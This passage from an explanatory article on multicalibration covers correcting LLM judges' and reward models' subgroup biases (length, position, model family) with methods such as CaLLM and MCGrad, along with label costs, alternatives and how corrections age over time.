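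Platt scaling raised accuracy by only about 1.4 points, so most of the gain came from the embeddings. But a model trained on embeddings and human choices can also learn what people like, much as a reward model does. The paper doesn't test a model trained on the embeddings without the judge's score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the judge's biases.

Adding features to MCGrad for which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's model family reduced the length error by another 32% on average, and by 43% to 49% on the three largest datasets. The position error fell by about a third on ArenaExpl and RewardBench, while the family error changed little. A suspected bias is therefore worth including as a feature.

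The results were weakest on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, order swapping did better than CaLLM on position (6.1 against 6.9) unless the researchers named the biases. On MT-Bench, CaLLM hardly changed the family error, but with so few pairs there was little measurable error to remove. The uncorrected judge's errors there were only two to three times the expected noise, and even a perfectly calibrated judge would show about 1.6 times the noise in a single subgroup.

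With a second judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, the method had the lowest error in 10 of 12 comparisons. It doesn't require access to the judge's internal states. With embeddings from a small separate model, it still beat the best existing remedy in 10 of 14 comparisons, although its length errors were larger.

### Errors that the features cannot see

A correction can't fix an error that its features don't help predict. The paper proves a limit on the error that can remain in a subgroup. Apart from imperfect fitting, the limit depends on how much of the judge's error the features fail to predict, multiplied by how much of the subgroup's membership they fail to predict. This product is divided by the subgroup's share of cases, so the limit is looser for rare subgroups.

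In the running example, suppose the features carry no information about length. The judge's errors are −0.15 and +0.15, so the unpredicted error has a standard deviation of 0.15. Half of the answers are long, so the unpredicted membership has a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit for long answers is

0.15 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.15,

which is the whole original error.

Suppose the features identify length correctly for 90% of both long and short answers. The best correction scores answers that look long at 0.58 and answers that look short at 0.82. The answers that are actually long then have an average score of 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.604, so they are still overrated by 0.054. The formula gives the same figure, 0.09 × 0.3 / 0.5. Making length a feature reduces the second quantity to zero, which is why naming a bias helps.

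Because the two quantities are multiplied, the correction can work as long as the features predict the judge's errors, even if they don't identify the subgroup. On the PKU data, a model predicting the answers' position from the features did no better than chance, yet the position error fell from 12.3 to 2.8.

### Models that need no correction

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 subgroups per dataset. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be nearly multicalibrated as well. These are the worst subgroup errors, measured by smooth ECE, on the medical dataset with 11,000 cases:

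| Model | No correction | Patching algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The patching algorithm helped only the last two models, which were already badly calibrated. It produced the same results for every model, including an accuracy of 83.5%. About 83% of the people in this dataset have the outcome "no", so a constant answer would be almost as accurate. The setting that did best in validation must therefore have largely discarded the original predictions.

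Correction was more useful for larger models on images and text, where it reduced the worst subgroup error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer that classified tissue images as cancerous or not, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For DistilBERT, a small language model that detected toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression, a global recalibration, reduced it further, to 0.032. Because global recalibration can work this well and needs no tuning, Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it first.

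In theory, ordinary training might be enough to correct subgroup errors. Training reduces a model's loss, and fixing any subgroup error that a simple correction could fix would reduce it further. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a large network with the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated for all subgroups that a sufficiently smaller network could identify. But the proof assumes perfect training and doesn't show which subgroups a particular network covers.

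### The price of held-out data

A correction generally needs labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that few errors remain there to learn from, even if it makes many on new cases. Hansen and colleagues recommend holding out data because reusing training data gave inconsistent results. But held-out cases can't be used to train the original model, so the study trained the uncorrected models on all the data that the corrected models had to split between training and correction. For neural networks on a mortgage dataset, reducing the worst subgroup error lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

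A rough calculation shows when a correction is worth its labels. If a cell has a true rate q and n labels, the measured rate has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n. Adjusting the scores to the measured rate therefore helps, on average, if the original error e satisfies

n > q(1 − q) / e².

| Original error, at a true rate of 70% | Labels per cell at which correction breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9 |
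| 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.02 | 525 |

Correcting a large error takes few labels, fewer than proving that it exists. Correcting small errors spread over many cells takes many labels. If 100 cells each have an error of 0.05, it takes about 8,400 labels before the corrections remove as much error as they add. Methods that take small steps or stop early do somewhat better than this calculation suggests, because they correct only part of an uncertain error.

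Boosting still requires many labels. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that their boosting method doesn't necessarily need fewer than the roughly ε^−4 labels that standard boosting methods need. For a permitted error of 0.05, that is about 20 times the ε^−3 minimum from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, ignoring constants. They also cite a recent result by Noarov and Roth that reaches ε^−3 without randomized predictions, although not by boosting.

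### Whether newer results overturn the sceptical finding

Jin and colleagues tested directly in 2025 whether ordinary training is enough to correct subgroup errors, and concluded that it often isn't. They fitted one set of two-level trees that could split on the score and on subgroup membership. The worst subgroup error, measured by smooth ECE, fell from 0.291 to 0.089 for skin lesions, from 0.282 to 0.087 for income and from 0.119 to 0.025 for toxic comments.

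These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The uncorrected income model was linear and very badly calibrated, a kind that Hansen and colleagues also found worth correcting. A simple multiaccuracy correction already reduced its error to 0.094. The corrections also used extra data that the uncorrected model didn't get, because Jin and colleagues kept its training set fixed. On a commuting-time dataset, the uncorrected model already had a low multicalibration error, and correction helped little.

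Tax and colleagues disagree with Hansen and colleagues more openly. They argue that isotonic regression doesn't achieve what MCGrad does, and that users don't have to sacrifice predictive performance. Their results at Meta support this for models with plenty of data, and their default settings avoid much of the tuning that made the older algorithms hard to use. But MCGrad's tiny gains on the smaller medical and credit datasets fit Hansen and colleagues' scepticism well.

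The finding applies least to prompted AI judges, because Hansen and colleagues studied models trained to predict the outcome being tested. Nobody has trained a prompted judge to match a particular set of human choices, so there is less reason to expect its subgroup errors to be small. The trade-off over data also differs, because the labels would otherwise be used to fine-tune the judge, which may not be possible with a closed model. The CaLLM results show large errors in prompted judges, although global recalibration removed many of them.

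A reward model is more like the models in the sceptical study, because it is trained to minimize a loss on human preferences. It may therefore need little correction on answers like those in its training data. We can be less confident of this for new kinds of answers, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that image classifiers had much larger hidden errors on familiar objects in unfamiliar forms.

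### Alternatives to correction

Reporting signed errors by subgroup is the alternative that takes the least work, and it lets users adjust the results for their own mix of cases. But reporting doesn't help when a program acts on the scores directly, as in best-of-n sampling.

Abstaining means sending the unreliable subgroup to human reviewers. The developer needs to know which subgroup is unreliable, but not the exact size of the error. In the running example, reviewers could find the 275 correct long answers that a corrected judge with a threshold of 0.70 would reject. The usual rule of deferring low-confidence answers wouldn't work here, because the long and short answers have the same score. The short answers would remain underrated unless someone corrected their scores.

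Collecting more labels in the bad subgroup makes sense when the subgroup is rare or its error is uncertain. The extra labels may also show that the subgroup contains opposite errors of its own, as the long answers did when split into code and prose. If the developer then fits a correction to all the cases together, the extra cases need lower weights so that the subgroup doesn't count for more than its actual share.

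Retraining is the natural choice for developers who own the model, and Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that it is often the better use of the labels. It can also teach a judge which of two long answers is better. Lowering the scores of all long answers by the same amount can't do this, because it leaves their order unchanged. But a retrained model makes new errors, so it needs a new audit.

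Some remedies need no labels. Order swapping reduced the median position error by 36% in the CaLLM tests, but it requires running the judge twice. It is a sensible first step when labels are scarce. A fitted subgroup correction is most useful when a program acts on the scores, the errors are large, and the developer has thousands of labels but can't retrain the model.

### How a correction ages

A correction is fitted to the errors of one judge on one population. If the judge improves, the old correction can make its scores worse. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.15, so a developer subtracts 0.15 from their scores. If a new version of the judge overrates them by only 0.05, the corrected scores are 0.10 too low. A fixed correction helps only while the new error has the same sign as the old one and is more than half its size.

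A tree-based correction is harder to predict because it also depends on the score. If every training case had a score of 0.70, the trees have no basis for correcting a new judge's score of 0.55. CaLLM's trees also use numbers from an embedding model, so replacing that model requires refitting the trees, even if the judge stays the same.

A good subgroup correction still works when the mix of known subgroups changes. But it may add error if the outcome rate within a subgroup changes or a new kind of answer appears, as when Fedorova and colleagues applied a correction fitted on PopQA to MMLU.

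Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad's safeguards may fail in this situation. The check in step 4 uses cases from the same period and population as the training data, so it can't detect a later change. For the worst-affected tenth of models on Meta's second platform, ECE rose by at least 8% in the first round of data collection and at least 26% in the second. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most of the increases to data setup mistakes, such as drawing the training and test cases from different populations. They don't report how a single correction performs over time.

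Developers can guard against these problems by storing the original scores alongside the corrected ones and regularly labelling a random sample of new cases. If the corrected scores have larger errors than the original ones, they can switch the correction off while they collect enough labels to fit a new one. The same comparison is needed for each new version of the judge before anyone uses its corrected scores.
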